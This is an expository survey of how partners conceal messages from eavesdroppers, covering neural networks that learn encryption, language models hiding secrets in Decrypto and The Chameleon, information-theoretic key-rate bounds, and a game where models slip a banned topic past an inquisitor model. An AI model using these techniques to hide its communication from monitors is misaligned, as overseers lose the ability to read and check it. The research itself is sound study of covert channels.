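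Bridge authorities responded by banning shared secret keys. The World Bridge Federation's Systems Policy (2000) forbids signals whose message is hidden from the declarer by "some key available only to the defenders". According to *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards*, a guide to the rules of the online club Bridge Club Live, nearly every regulating authority does the same.

### Networks that learned to encrypt

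Bridge players invented their ciphers, and *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016) tested whether neural networks could also learn to encrypt with a shared key without being shown a cipher. The researchers, then at Google Brain, trained three small networks as the speaker, the teammate and the eavesdropper.

In the main experiment, the message and the key were random strings of 16 bits. The speaker network received both and produced 16 numbers between −1 and 1. The teammate received these numbers and the key, while the eavesdropper received only the numbers. Each tried to reconstruct the message.

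Training adjusted the eavesdropper to get as few bits wrong as possible. It adjusted the speaker and teammate together to reduce the sum of the teammate's error and this penalty:

$$\frac{(N/2 - E)^2}{(N/2)^2}$$

Here *N* is the length of the message and *E* is the number of bits the eavesdropper gets wrong. The penalty is zero when the eavesdropper gets half the bits wrong, as it would by guessing. Abadi and Andersen didn't aim for more errors than that, because an eavesdropper that got every bit wrong could become perfect by reversing all its answers. They alternated between training the speaker and teammate on one batch of examples and training the eavesdropper on two.

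In one successful run, the teammate improved first and the eavesdropper gradually followed. After about 10,000 steps, the speaker and teammate began to reverse the eavesdropper's progress, and by about 15,000 they had nearly reached their goals. Reversing one bit of the key typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 numbers in their cipher's output, so the cipher was not XOR, where only one position would change.

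The researchers then froze the speaker and teammate and trained five new eavesdroppers from scratch for each pair, each for up to 250,000 steps. This test is in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, because a new eavesdropper can train at length against the finished method and lacks only the key. It also removes any benefit the teammate got from training alongside the speaker.

Of 20 runs, six failed before this test. In the other 14, the new eavesdroppers got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. Ten of the 20 runs met Abadi and Andersen's criterion for success. It required the teammate to get at most 0.05 bits wrong on average and the eavesdropper at least six. Even the ciphers from these ten runs leaked information by Shannon's standard. XOR with the same 16-bit key, which needs no training, would have left any eavesdropper with eight wrong bits on average.

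A second experiment removed the shared key. Only the teammate had a secret key, and a fourth network turned it into a public key that everyone could see, as in public-key encryption. In most runs, a newly trained eavesdropper decoded messages nearly as well as the teammate. In one run, five new eavesdroppers failed, but when the speaker and teammate trained further, the eavesdropper could read their messages. Abadi and Andersen thought this run had probably succeeded through obscurity.

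They also acknowledged that their approach gives much weaker guarantees than classical cryptography. A standard security proof covers every attacker within stated limits, but they tested only a handful of trained networks, and a better attacker might have broken all their ciphers. The work is best read as an early demonstration that networks can learn to use a key.

### What a key proves

The eavesdropper influenced the weights of Abadi and Andersen's speaker network during training. Once trained, the speaker takes in only a message and a key, and it protects the message without estimating what information the eavesdropper has or how the eavesdropper will interpret the output.

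Language models playing Decrypto can do the same by accident. In one experiment, Lupu and colleagues asked the speaker, just after it gave its hints, to predict the eavesdropper's guess. They publish several answers from the first turn of a game where the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and the code was 1-4-3. Llama 3.1-70B gave the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric", and correctly concluded that the eavesdropper could only guess at random.

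Two reasoning models of the time did worse. OpenAI's o1 gave the same three hints and predicted that the eavesdropper would answer 1-4-3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the four keywords among the things the eavesdropper knew. It then gave "ceremony" in place of "wedding" and made the same prediction. In another trial, o1 was told explicitly that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords, and it still predicted 1-4-3.

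Both models had given hints that they expected the eavesdropper to decode, which is a bad failure for a speaker trying to keep a secret. The random order of the keywords still protected them as well as it protected Llama, and the eavesdropper had a 1 in 24 chance in every case. A scorer who looked only at the guesses would almost always have recorded a success for all three speakers. The key explains why the teammate could decode the hints and the eavesdropper couldn't, so a success isn't evidence that the speaker considered the eavesdropper.

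## Recognising an ally who already knows the secret

A teammate in Decrypto must work out a code it has never seen. An ally, in the sense used here, is a teammate who already knows the secret and needs to recognise others who know it. In The Chameleon, for example, the speaker's allies know the secret word and have to judge from the speaker's clue whether the speaker knows it too.

In The Chameleon, the ally's private input is the secret word itself. In the earlier notation, *K* is the same as *C*, so *I*(*C*;*K* | *U*,*Z*) becomes *H*(*C* | *U*,*Z*), the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty about the word after hearing the clue. With 16 possible words, this uncertainty is 4 bits before anyone speaks, and each clue lowers it on average. The ally therefore has the full advantage from the start, whereas Decrypto's teammate gains one when the hints connect the keywords to the code.

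A blunt hint always convinces an ally that the speaker knows the secret. If the secret word is "pizza", a player who opens with "pizza" either knows it or has made a very lucky guess. The ally's success rate is therefore a poor measure of the speaker's skill, because a speaker who ignores the eavesdropper can still get a perfect rate.

### How much a clue proves

An ally should ask how much likelier the clue is from a player who knows the word than from one who doesn't. Let *D_w*(*u*) be the probability that an informed player gives the clue *u* when the secret word is *w*. Suppose that the chameleon speaks first, picks one of the *K* possible words at random (*K* is a number from here on) and gives a clue for it, just as an informed player would. For the true word *w\**, the ratio is

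$$\frac{D_{w^*}(u)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_w D_w(u)} = K \cdot P(w^* \mid u)$$

*P*(*w\** | *u*) is the probability that an ideal eavesdropper would assign to the true word after hearing the clue. Against a perfect imitator, the strength of the proof and the size of the leak are therefore equal up to the factor *K*. A copy of the speaker's model is well suited to be this imitator, since it can treat any word on the list as the secret and generate a clue for it.

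The ally still has an easier task, because it only has to answer a yes-or-no question, while the eavesdropper has to pick one word out of 16. In a four-player game, an ally faces three other players, two of whom know the word, so before any of them speaks, each has a 67% chance of knowing it.

| Words that the clue fits equally well | Eavesdropper guesses the word | Ally's confidence that the speaker knows it |
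|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 67% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 97% |

A clue that fits four of the words gives the ally most of the confidence a clue can provide, while leaving the eavesdropper a 25% chance of guessing the secret. A clue that fits only one word adds just eight percentage points to the ally's confidence and reveals the secret to the eavesdropper.

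A blunt clue also makes it harder for later speakers to prove that they know the word. After earlier clues *h*, the ratio becomes *P*(*w\** | *u*,*h*) / *P*(*w\** | *h*), the factor by which the new clue raises the eavesdropper's probability for the true word. If the first clue raises that probability to 85%, no later clue can raise it by more than a factor of 1.18, and the chameleon can then give as good a clue as anyone.

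In an example game from Karabag and colleagues, four copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, played with the category "historical periods". The secret word was "industrial revolution", which one of the four didn't know. They said "factory", "steam", "textiles" and "coal". The player who said "textiles" knew the word and voted for the player who said "steam".

### What a team could achieve

Karabag and colleagues first work out how well a team could do in principle. They assume that the non-chameleons agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows this strategy but not the word. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the word as the key. Players in the real game make no such agreement, but little could be proved without assuming one, because the players could be doing anything. Copies of one model come close to meeting the assumption because the team and the chameleon all have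 the same habits.

The team wins only if it votes out the chameleon and the chameleon then fails to guess the word. The simplest strategy is to ignore the word altogether. Everyone gives a clue that would suit any word on the list, and everyone votes for the first player. With *N* players and *K* words, the team wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For four players and 16 words, this is 15/64, or about 23%. Voting at random gives the same result, so the team doesn't need to agree on whom to accuse.

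Strategies close to this one can't do much better. If each clue is about equally likely whichever word is secret, the chameleon learns little about the word but can also blend in, so the team's chance of winning stays near 1/*N*.

At the other extreme, the clues for any two words are clearly different. The chameleon can then compare all the clues with what each word would have produced, and the upper bound on the team's chance of winning falls exponentially as players are added. This bound is loose for small games. With four players and 16 words, it limits the team's chance only if the clue probabilities for any two words overlap by less than about 30%.

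In the best strategy that Karabag and colleagues analyse, each player narrows the previous player's list. With four players and 15 words, the first player names 12 words, the second names nine of those 12, the third six of those nine, and the fourth three of those six. Informed players always keep the secret word and choose the rest at random. The chameleon has to drop three words without knowing which one is the secret, so its chance of dropping the secret is one in five if it speaks first and one in two if it speaks last.

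If the chameleon drops the secret, the other players notice at once, reveal nothing more useful and vote it out. The chameleon can infer that the secret is one of the three words it dropped, but its guess is still wrong two times out of three. If nobody drops the secret, everyone votes for the first player. The team wins about a third of its games this way, and as the number of players grows, the team's advantage over the simple strategy grows with the logarithm of *N*. A one-word clue can't list 12 words, but a series of clues that each rule out a few candidates would work similarly.

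### What language models do

In the experiments, each team played 100 games against each chameleon, which was either a fourth copy of the team's model or GPT-5. The categories were the board game's original 20 and 54 more that GPT-4o generated.

| Team | Wins against own copy | Copy voted out | Copy then guesses word | Wins against GPT-5 | GPT-5 voted out | GPT-5 then guesses word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
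| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% | 3% | 45% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% | 1% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% | 6% | 35% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% | 2% | 23% | 91% |

The GPT-5 team identified the chameleon far more often than the 25% expected from blind voting, but it lost every game because the chameleon always guessed the word. A team that ignored the word would have won about 23% of its games. Karabag and colleagues excluded games in which a model's output ran past 5,000 tokens, which left 84 for GPT-5. That is enough to show the difference, since a team with no wins in 84 games is unlikely to have a true win rate above about 4%.

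Most of the leaked information came from the first clue. When Karabag and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first non-chameleon's clue, it guessed the secret about 85% of the time, compared with about 95% when it had all the clues. Later clues revealed less, perhaps because later players adjusted to what they had heard.

An eavesdropper can benefit from a clue without being a copy of the teammate, or even a language model. Karabag and colleagues also scored each candidate word by how often it appeared with the clue in web search results. GPT-4o's clues were so blunt that after a single one, the top-scoring word was correct about 40% of the time, against 6% for a random guess.

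The team's votes may also understate how much its members could tell about each other. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the chameleon's identity from the internal activations of three open models as they processed the game. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. (For the secret word, the models' answers were more accurate, but Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method there.) So some failures to spot the chameleon may come from how a model uses the evidence rather than from a lack of evidence in the clues.

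### When the eavesdropper is a weak copy

Qwen3 32B looks like the best team in the table when the chameleon is its own copy, winning 11% of games, but it wins only 2% against GPT-5. The team was the same in both cases, so the higher figure is partly due to the weaker chameleon, which guessed the word 71% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5. A weak copy makes a speaker's concealment look better than it is, because a word that the listener was too weak to find scores the same as a well-hidden one.

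A win rate also reflects both concealment and recognition. GPT-5 was better at both blending in and guessing, and Qwen3 teams voted it out in 23% of games, down from 38%. If only the guessing had changed, the team would have won about 3% of its games, and if only the voting had changed, about 7%. The guesses are therefore a better measure of concealment than the win rate.

With about 100 games per opponent, these differences could be due to chance. Calculated from the percentages and the numbers of valid games, Qwen3's record was 11 wins in 100 games against its copy and 2 in 97 against GPT-5. If both opponents were equally hard to beat, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. But this is the largest of five such comparisons, and the chance that at least one of five would look this extreme is about 9%. There are even fewer guesses to compare, because a chameleon guesses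 the word only if the team votes it out. The copy guessed correctly 27 times out of 38 and GPT-5 20 times out of 22, a difference that would appear by chance about 11% of the time.

The results for the other teams are inconclusive. GPT-4o's wins also fell, from 6% to 1%, but those of GPT-4.1 and Llama hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 4 of 89 games against its copy and 5 of 83 against GPT-5, and its copy was the better guesser, at 92% to 83%. This would be expected if the problem is that some copies are weak, rather than that they are copies. Gemini is a strong model, so GPT-5 was no better an eavesdropper than Gemini's own copy. In a shorter conference version of the study, Karabag and colleagues report only the results against GPT-5, which they chose as the most successful chameleon.

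Karabag and colleagues also tried two ways of making the teams more secretive. In one, they told the players to be as cryptic as possible, at level 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. In the other, which they call steering, they recorded the model's internal activity when it was told to play at level 3 and at level 9, and used the difference to push it towards concealment as it chose its clue. Llama's clues for "Burger King" changed from "Whopper", "bun" and "patty" to "sandwich", "fries" and "vessel".

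| Team | Copy guesses word | GPT-5 guesses word | Wins against copy | Wins against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 82% | 6% | 5% |
| with instructions | 68% | 84% | 7% | 3% |
| with steering | 48% | 63% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71% | 91% | 11% | 2% |
| with instructions | 68% | 91% | 13% | 2% |
| with steering | 56% | 88% | 18% | 3% |

The instructions seemed to help Llama when its copy was guessing, lowering correct guesses by 18 points, but GPT-5 found the word as often as before. Steering Qwen3 lowered its copy's correct guesses by 15 points and GPT-5's by three. Each guess rate comes from only about 19 to 42 games, so no single comparison proves much, but in all four cases the improvement was larger against the copy than against GPT-5. Llama's steered clues do seem to have been harder for both guessers.

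*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a cleaner demonstration, although it was a study of something else. He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three other hidden-role games and tested it at intervals as the chameleon against a team played by Google's Gemma 3 27B. After 180 rounds of training, Qwen won 58 of 60 games. After 240, it had deteriorated, making remarks such as "I need to eat some cheese", and it won 40 of the same 60 deals. When voted out, it guessed the word 37% of the time, down from 92%. Gemma's team therefore won 20 games instead of 2, although Gemma itself had not changed.

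### Scoring one clue at a time

A benchmark from 2026 avoids the vote and the small samples by scoring single clues. A model sees 12 candidate words and the secret one, and writes a message of up to five words. Another model then plays both listeners in separate prompts. As the ally, it gets the secret word *w* and has to pick the real message *m* out of a set *M* that also contains five vague decoys. As the eavesdropper, it gets only the candidates *W* and the message, and has to pick the secret word. The two basic measures are the probabilities that it gives to the right answers:

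$$\text{utility} = P(m \mid w, M), \qquad \text{leakage} = P(w \mid m, W)$$

A combined score from 0 to 100 rewards a clue's utility to the ally and penalises its leakage to the eavesdropper. For example, "mind" as a clue for "psychology" has a utility of 100 and a leakage of 97.5, which leaves a score of 2.5.

Three different models took turns as the pair of listeners, which shows what happens when the clues stay the same and only the listeners change. For clues by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

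| Model playing both listeners | Utility | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 77 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92 | 74 | 20 |

Mixtral was worse in both roles, but the two weaknesses don't cancel out. A weak model loses more as eavesdropper than as ally, because recognising the real message is easy and finding the word is hard. The benchmark's designers checked for one kind of same-model bias by comparing the scores each listener model gave its own clues with those it gave others' clues. The differences were small and went in both directions, which is good evidence against favouritism, but the comparison doesn't test whether a stronger eavesdropper would have found more of the words.

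Most models scored between 21 and 35 without special prompting. Two of the more recent ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored only 22 and 21. Giving just a synonym for the category scored 28, so here, too, many models would have scored higher by revealing almost nothing about the secret.

People scored 59, but comparing this with the models' scores is not entirely fair. Three people wrote a clue for each item and only the best one counted, while the models had no such selection. The models were also told to give a strong hint and to think about what sets the secret word apart from the other candidates. The human participants were told to make the word hard for an uninformed reader to guess and to avoid its most distinctive feature. "Mind" is a sensible answer under the models' instructions but a bad one under the participants'. Part of the gap may therefore come from the groups' different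 aims.

### Training models to hold back

Some models state the secret outright instead of hinting at it. In a tournament in *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), five of ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue in The Chameleon, and six named the secret location in a similar game called Spyfall. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o kept the word out of their clues but said it in most of the discussions that followed, though the prompt hadn't warned them that the chameleon would read their messages.

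Training can make a model less likely to name the secret word, even when the training covers only other games. Before He and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-4B named the word in 90% of its speeches as an informed player in The Chameleon. After they trained it to imitate stronger models' winning turns in the three other games, the rate fell to 28%.

The next stage rewarded the model for winning those games, and some of the old habit came back, with the share of clues that simply gave the word rising from 5% to 20%. He et al. found that this stage taught players to coordinate their votes and share private information more openly. That helps in Werewolves, one of the training games, where the villagers have to pool what they know to find the killers among them. An informed player who does the same in The Chameleon will convince every ally but also reveal the word to the chameleon.

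## Public and private history of earlier rounds

On the first turn of Decrypto, the random order of the keywords hides the code completely. From the second turn on, the players also have a history of earlier rounds. A public history, such as Decrypto's record of past hints and codes, helps the eavesdropper reduce the teammate's advantage, while a private history that only the speaker and teammate hold can act as a key that grows with every round.

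### How the public record erodes the key

In the earlier game with the keywords star, jazz, thunder and plane, the first code was 2-3-4, so the record has "bass" under 2, "Zeus" under 3 and "takeoff" under 4. Suppose the second code is 3-1-4. Codes don't repeat, so 23 are still possible, and an eavesdropper with no other information would guess right about 4% of the time.

A careless speaker might offer "lightning", "planet" and "runway". The eavesdropper matches "lightning" with "Zeus" and "runway" with "takeoff", which leaves only 3-1-4 and 3-2-4. "Planet" has nothing to do with "bass", so 3-1-4 is much more likely. Digit 1 had no hints in the record, but the eavesdropper could still find it by elimination.

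The keywords also have aspects that the first turn didn't touch. The Thunder are Oklahoma City's basketball team, Michelin awards stars to restaurants, and a plane is a carpenter's tool. If the eavesdropper can place only the hints that resemble earlier ones, the choice of aspect makes a large difference:

| Hints for 3-1-4 | Hints the eavesdropper can place | Codes left | Chance of an intercept |
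|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, Michelin, carpenter | none | 23 | 4% |
| Oklahoma, Michelin, runway | "runway" under 4 | 5 | 20% |
| lightning, Michelin, runway | "lightning" under 3, "runway" under 4 | 2 | at least 50% |

If the teammate always decodes the hints, the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty equals the information the keywords add. This uncertainty is 4.5 bits in the first row, 2.3 in the second and at most 1 in the third. The unused aspects restore nearly all of the first turn's secrecy, provided that the teammate can decode a hint that relies on the basketball team.

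Each aspect works only once, because the reveal adds it to the record. Two aspects narrow down the keyword far more than either does alone. "Zeus" could be a hint for "Greece" or "father", and "Oklahoma" for "musical" or "prairie", but few words other than "thunder" and "storm" fit both. Suppose that each hint fits one in 20 of the 680 words in the pool, independently of the other. An eavesdropper who knew the pool would have 34 candidates after one hint and about two after the second. Once the eavesdropper has worked out the keyword, it can recognize a hint to any aspect of it. A fresh aspect therefore helps protect the current code but makes later ones easier to guess. By the eighth turn, the record contains 21 hints, about five for each keyword.

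Lupu and colleagues built simple rule-based players that make this process explicit. The players use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The speaker picks a hint at random from the *K* nouns most similar to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. The teammate matches each hint to the most similar keyword. The eavesdropper doesn't have the keywords, so it averages the embeddings of all past hints for each digit and assigns the new hints to digits in the way that best matches those averages overall.

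The average is in effect an estimate of the missing keyword. If the hints scatter independently around the keyword, the error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hints, so four hints give half the error of one.

With a small *K*, the speaker keeps choosing hints from the same few words closely associated with the keyword. Lupu and colleagues found that the teammate then decodes well but the hints are easier to intercept. A larger *K* spreads the hints more widely, which makes the pair very hard to beat as long as the speaker and teammate use the same embedding. The teammate can follow a remote hint because it compares the hint with the keyword itself, while the eavesdropper has only a few scattered examples.

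### A private record as a growing key

Now suppose that the speaker and teammate have also played some practice rounds where nobody could overhear them. The speaker can then hint at "tiger" with "the animal you missed in round three". The teammate looks it up, and an equally clever eavesdropper has nowhere to look. (Decrypto's rules forbid such hints, since they don't rely on public information.)

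Ueli Maurer worked out how much secrecy a history like this can supply in *Secret Key Agreement by Public Discussion from Common Information* (1993). The speaker has observations *X*, the teammate has *Y* and the eavesdropper has *Z*, and all three come from some joint source that produces new observations repeatedly. The speaker and teammate may talk for as long as they like, but the eavesdropper hears every word. Maurer defined the secret key rate *S* as the most secret bits per observation that they can agree on this way, and proved that

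$$I(X;Y) - \min\big[I(X;Z),\, I(Y;Z)\big] \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min\big[I(X;Y),\, I(X;Y \mid Z)\big]$$

The upper bound is the smaller of *I*(*X*;*Y*), the information the partners have in common, and *I*(*X*;*Y* | *Z*), the limit from Gisin and Wolf that accounts for the eavesdropper's knowledge. The partners can always achieve the lower bound. When it is negative, it guarantees nothing, although methods like the one with the satellite may still produce a key.

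Partners can distil a key from a history that has partly leaked. For example, suppose they both remember three private coin tosses and know that the eavesdropper saw two of them, but not which two. No single toss is safe to use, but they can agree in public to use whether the number of heads was even or odd. This depends on the toss the eavesdropper missed, so it gives them one perfectly secret bit. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is 3 bits and both *I*(*X*;*Z*) and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) are 2 bits, so the lower bound is 1 bit. The upper bound is also 1 bit, so no method can do better.

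If the eavesdropper had seen all three tosses, the partners would have nothing left to distil. The general argument follows from the definition of conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X,Z)$$

If the eavesdropper saw everything the teammate saw, *Z* includes *Y*, so the eavesdropper has no uncertainty about *Y*. Both terms on the right are then zero, and so is the key rate. The teammate can still make random choices that the eavesdropper can't see, but the speaker can't see them either. No amount of public conversation helps, because both listeners receive every sentence.

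A public history therefore can't create a key, but it can make an existing one less secret. In Decrypto, both partners know the keywords from the start, so *X* and *Y* are the same and *I*(*X*;*Y* | *Z*) is the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the keywords. This uncertainty starts at 37.6 bits and falls, on average, as the game reveals more codes.

A private history between copies of one model can be easier to reconstruct than one between humans, because the eavesdropper has the same weights. If the practice rounds ran at temperature zero from prompts the eavesdropper knows, it could in principle rerun them and recover the transcript, so the history would be worth zero bits. The advantage comes only from the parts it can't predict, such as randomly drawn codes and randomly sampled words. Both teammates can read these random draws in the private transcript, so the draws can serve as a key.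 If each practice hint had 3 bits of uncertainty for someone who knew the prompts, ten hints would be worth up to 30 bits, nearly as much as Decrypto's keywords.

### People who overheard every word

Maurer's result implies that a perfect listener who heard the whole conversation would do as well as the person it was meant for. Human overhearers often do worse. In an experiment by Schober and Clark (1989), one person told a partner how to arrange a set of unusual figures while someone else listened and tried to do the same task. The overhearers were less accurate than the partners, even when they had heard everything from the start, and those who began listening in the third round did worse than those who had heard the whole game.

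The figures in experiments like this are often tangrams, silhouettes made from a few geometric pieces, which have no standard names. Speakers start with long descriptions and gradually shorten them. In an example from *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one speaker first described a figure as someone who seemed to be trying to climb stairs, with one foot far above the other. By the sixth round the speaker called it "stair climber", and the whole exchange had shrunk from 54 words to four.

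Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark used the same task to find out how speakers treat people who were present for the earlier rounds but didn't take part in them. A speaker described 12 tangrams to one partner six times and then started again with a second partner. The second partner had spent the first six rounds in one of four situations:

| Second partner during the first six rounds | Time for their own first round | Speaker's words per figure |
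|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the speaker as a silent participant | 70 seconds | 15 |
| Watched and heard everything by video from another room | 128 seconds | 23 |
| Sat in the room and heard everything, but couldn't see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |
| Did something else in another room | 196 seconds | 30 |

Hearing the descriptions without seeing the figures was no help at all. These bystanders were like an eavesdropper in Decrypto who has the past hints but never learns the codes. More surprisingly, the people watching by video had the same information as the silent participants, and the speakers knew it, but the first round still took nearly twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers can't be sure that someone outside the conversation is paying attention and keeping up. If so, part of the difference comes from the speaker's doubts and not from what the listener knows.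 (There were only eight groups in each situation, and the video groups were from a different university, although all the groups were about equally fast with their first partners.)

A later study, *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2023), measured accuracy directly, using a drawing game. One player sketched one of four similar chairs, and the other had to pick it out. As pairs drew the same chairs repeatedly, their accuracy rose from 76% to 90% and their drawings became simpler. New participants then tried to identify the chairs from the finished drawings. Some saw one pair's drawings in their original order, and others saw a mixture from many pairs.

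| Who identified the chairs | Gain in accuracy from first round to last |
|---|---|
| Original partners | 15.9 points |
| Outsiders with one pair's full history | 15.8 points |
| Outsiders with drawings from many pairs | 5.6 points |

The outsiders with the full history were less accurate overall than the partners (75% against 88%), but they improved just as much. If the pairs' shared history had helped the partners more than the outsiders, the partners' lead should have grown with each round. It stayed about the same, so it probably came from a difference that was there from the beginning. In this version of the game, the partners watched each drawing take shape and could stop the sketcher by answering, while the outsiders saw only the finished picture.

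Hawkins and colleagues then repeated the game with 65 new pairs but did not let the partner interrupt. This time the partners did no better than outsiders who saw the pairs' drawings in order, as Maurer's bound predicts when the eavesdropper has the full history. However, this is a null result from one type of game, and the pairs had no reason to hide their meaning, unlike the human partners in other experiments who try to conceal it.

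The evidence from written conversations is more mixed. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed newcomers transcripts from an online tangram game and asked which of the 12 figures the players meant. Even with transcripts from different games in random order, the newcomers got 62% right, compared with 8.3% by chance. Six rounds of play together had not produced anything like a private language, though the newcomers found the final round's descriptions somewhat harder than the first round's.

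To measure how much the history helps, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games with unusually idiosyncratic descriptions. Each of 196 newcomers read every transcript from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35. If a newcomer would get 60% right with shuffled transcripts, they would get about 77% right in the original order, and an original player would get about 94%.

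So a large gap remained even though these newcomers had the complete written history. The players could ask questions when they were confused, and the answers addressed their own confusion rather than a later reader's. Boyce and colleagues also warn that the two groups may have differed in effort and time on the task. Their data can't separate these explanations, but neither involves information missing from the transcript.

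### What a full transcript leaves

Most of the disadvantages of a human overhearer, including poorer memory of the conversation, disappear or become easy to remove when the overhearer is a language model. In *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), three people took turns playing computer chess while the other two talked nearby. In later written recall, they remembered less of the conversation they had overheard than of those they had joined, and were less accurate about who had said what. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues chose the chess game because real overhearers are usually busy with something else, so the study doesn't separate the effect of overhearing from that of distraction. A model with the transcript in its prompt doesn't have to recall the conversation from memory and isn't busy with another task. It can still overlook something in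 a long text, but so can the teammate.

Decrypto also removes the teammate's advantage of being able to interrupt. The teammate gets three hints, can't ask about them, and makes one guess. That guess is its only feedback to the speaker, and the eavesdropper sees it too. If the teammate once took "biology" to mean "mother", the speaker can avoid similar hints in future, but the whole exchange is in the public record.

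Tailoring hints to the teammate is useful against a human eavesdropper because people have different associations. When the teammate and eavesdropper are copies of one model, a hint that suits one suits the other equally well. An eavesdropper with the full transcript is therefore at a disadvantage only if it lacks private input that the teammate has, such as the keywords.

The same history can be presented to the two listeners in different formats. The teammate's past guesses may appear in its transcript as its own turns in a conversation, but in the eavesdropper's as a report about another player. This difference could affect how well a real model uses the history, so an experimenter should give it to both listeners in the same format.

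Boyce and colleagues tested a model on their tangram descriptions, but without the history of earlier rounds. They used CLIP, which matches images with captions, and trained a small additional network to correct its bias toward some figures. Together, they identified the right figure for 55% of the descriptions not used in training. In the ten idiosyncratic games, the model did worse than even the people who read the transcripts in shuffled order. Boyce and colleagues suggest that those people could still learn a group's nicknames from the other transcripts, while CLIP processed each description on its own. This supports the idea that history matters, but it doesn't show how well a model would do with the full transcript.

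### The Aesopian Author

The Aesopian Author comes closer to a test of private history. Its two readers are a critic, meant to recognise the banned topic, and an inquisitor, meant to miss it. Both are Gemini 2.5 Pro and both receive every new story, but only the critic keeps the earlier ones, while the inquisitor keeps a dossier of its own verdicts. In Maurer's terms, *Z* is what the eavesdropper retains, so deleting the inquisitor's copies of the stories gives the author and critic a private history after the fact. The author can then build up a hidden meaning over several stories that look harmless one at a time.

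The author has up to ten attempts. It gets a strike whenever both readers see the banned topic, and three strikes end the game. Ahuja and colleagues averaged the results over 20 fictional settings:

| Author | Successes | Both readers see nothing banned | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (writes only approved stories) | 0.40 | 8.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 5.70 | 1.30 |
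| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 5.15 | 0.85 |

Every author beat the control, but none succeeded often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total is low partly because its games ended early, after about six stories on average. It succeeded with roughly 14% of the stories it wrote, compared with 22% for GPT-5 and 4% for the control.

These figures overstate how well the authors favoured the critic, because they leave out the opposite error, in which only the inquisitor sees the banned topic. GPT-5's three outcomes add up to 8.20 stories out of a possible ten. If it wrote all ten, the remaining 1.8 were of this kind, and its net advantage was only 0.4 stories per game, still better than the control's, which was slightly negative.

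It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's success came from the critic's private history. All its successes involved texts that weren't stories, such as dry official manuals. In one setting, about the loss of personal identity, the inquisitor took the manuals at face value, but the critic read them as an allegory of how the state forced the author to write sterile prose. That interpretation comes more easily to a reader who has the author's earlier work and can see the change in style.

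The inquisitor's file also mattered. It includes a profile that describes the author as either loyal to the state or not. When the profile was unfavourable, all the models did much worse and GPT-5 never succeeded. GPT-5 also wrote many harmless stories, which Ahuja and colleagues interpret as a way of building trust. Each of these would have added another innocent verdict to the file. An ideal inquisitor could only benefit from the file, but a real one may rely on it too much, so the author can use that history against it.

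The critic's advantage in this game could therefore come from the stories it keeps, from the inquisitor's profile and dossier, or from both. To measure how much the private history contributes, one could let the inquisitor keep the stories too, change nothing else, and see how much the success rate falls, if at all.

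## Exclusive context and background knowledge

A teammate can also have useful knowledge unrelated to earlier rounds. Exclusive context is background material that some players have and others lack, and that nobody issued as a key. Schneier (2010), in *Social Steganography*, quotes an example from the researcher danah boyd. Carmen, who had just broken up with her boyfriend, wrote a message that everyone could see but only her friends knew enough to interpret. Her mother understood it differently.

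In principle, exclusive context can give a teammate the same advantage as a key, but the speaker has to do more to use it. In Decrypto, the speaker knows from the rules that the teammate has the keywords, and every hint must point to one of them. With exclusive context, the speaker usually has to notice that it shares some material with the teammate that the eavesdropper lacks, and then find a hint that depends on that material.

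Linguists and philosophers call such shared material common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, roughly the information that people in a conversation presume they share. The presumption matters as well as the information, as an example in Clark and Murphy's *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982) shows. A woman mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. He may have met many men that day, but he knows she has heard about only one of them, Jacques, so she must mean him. An eavesdropper who had followed Pierre all that day would know about every meeting but not which man she meant.

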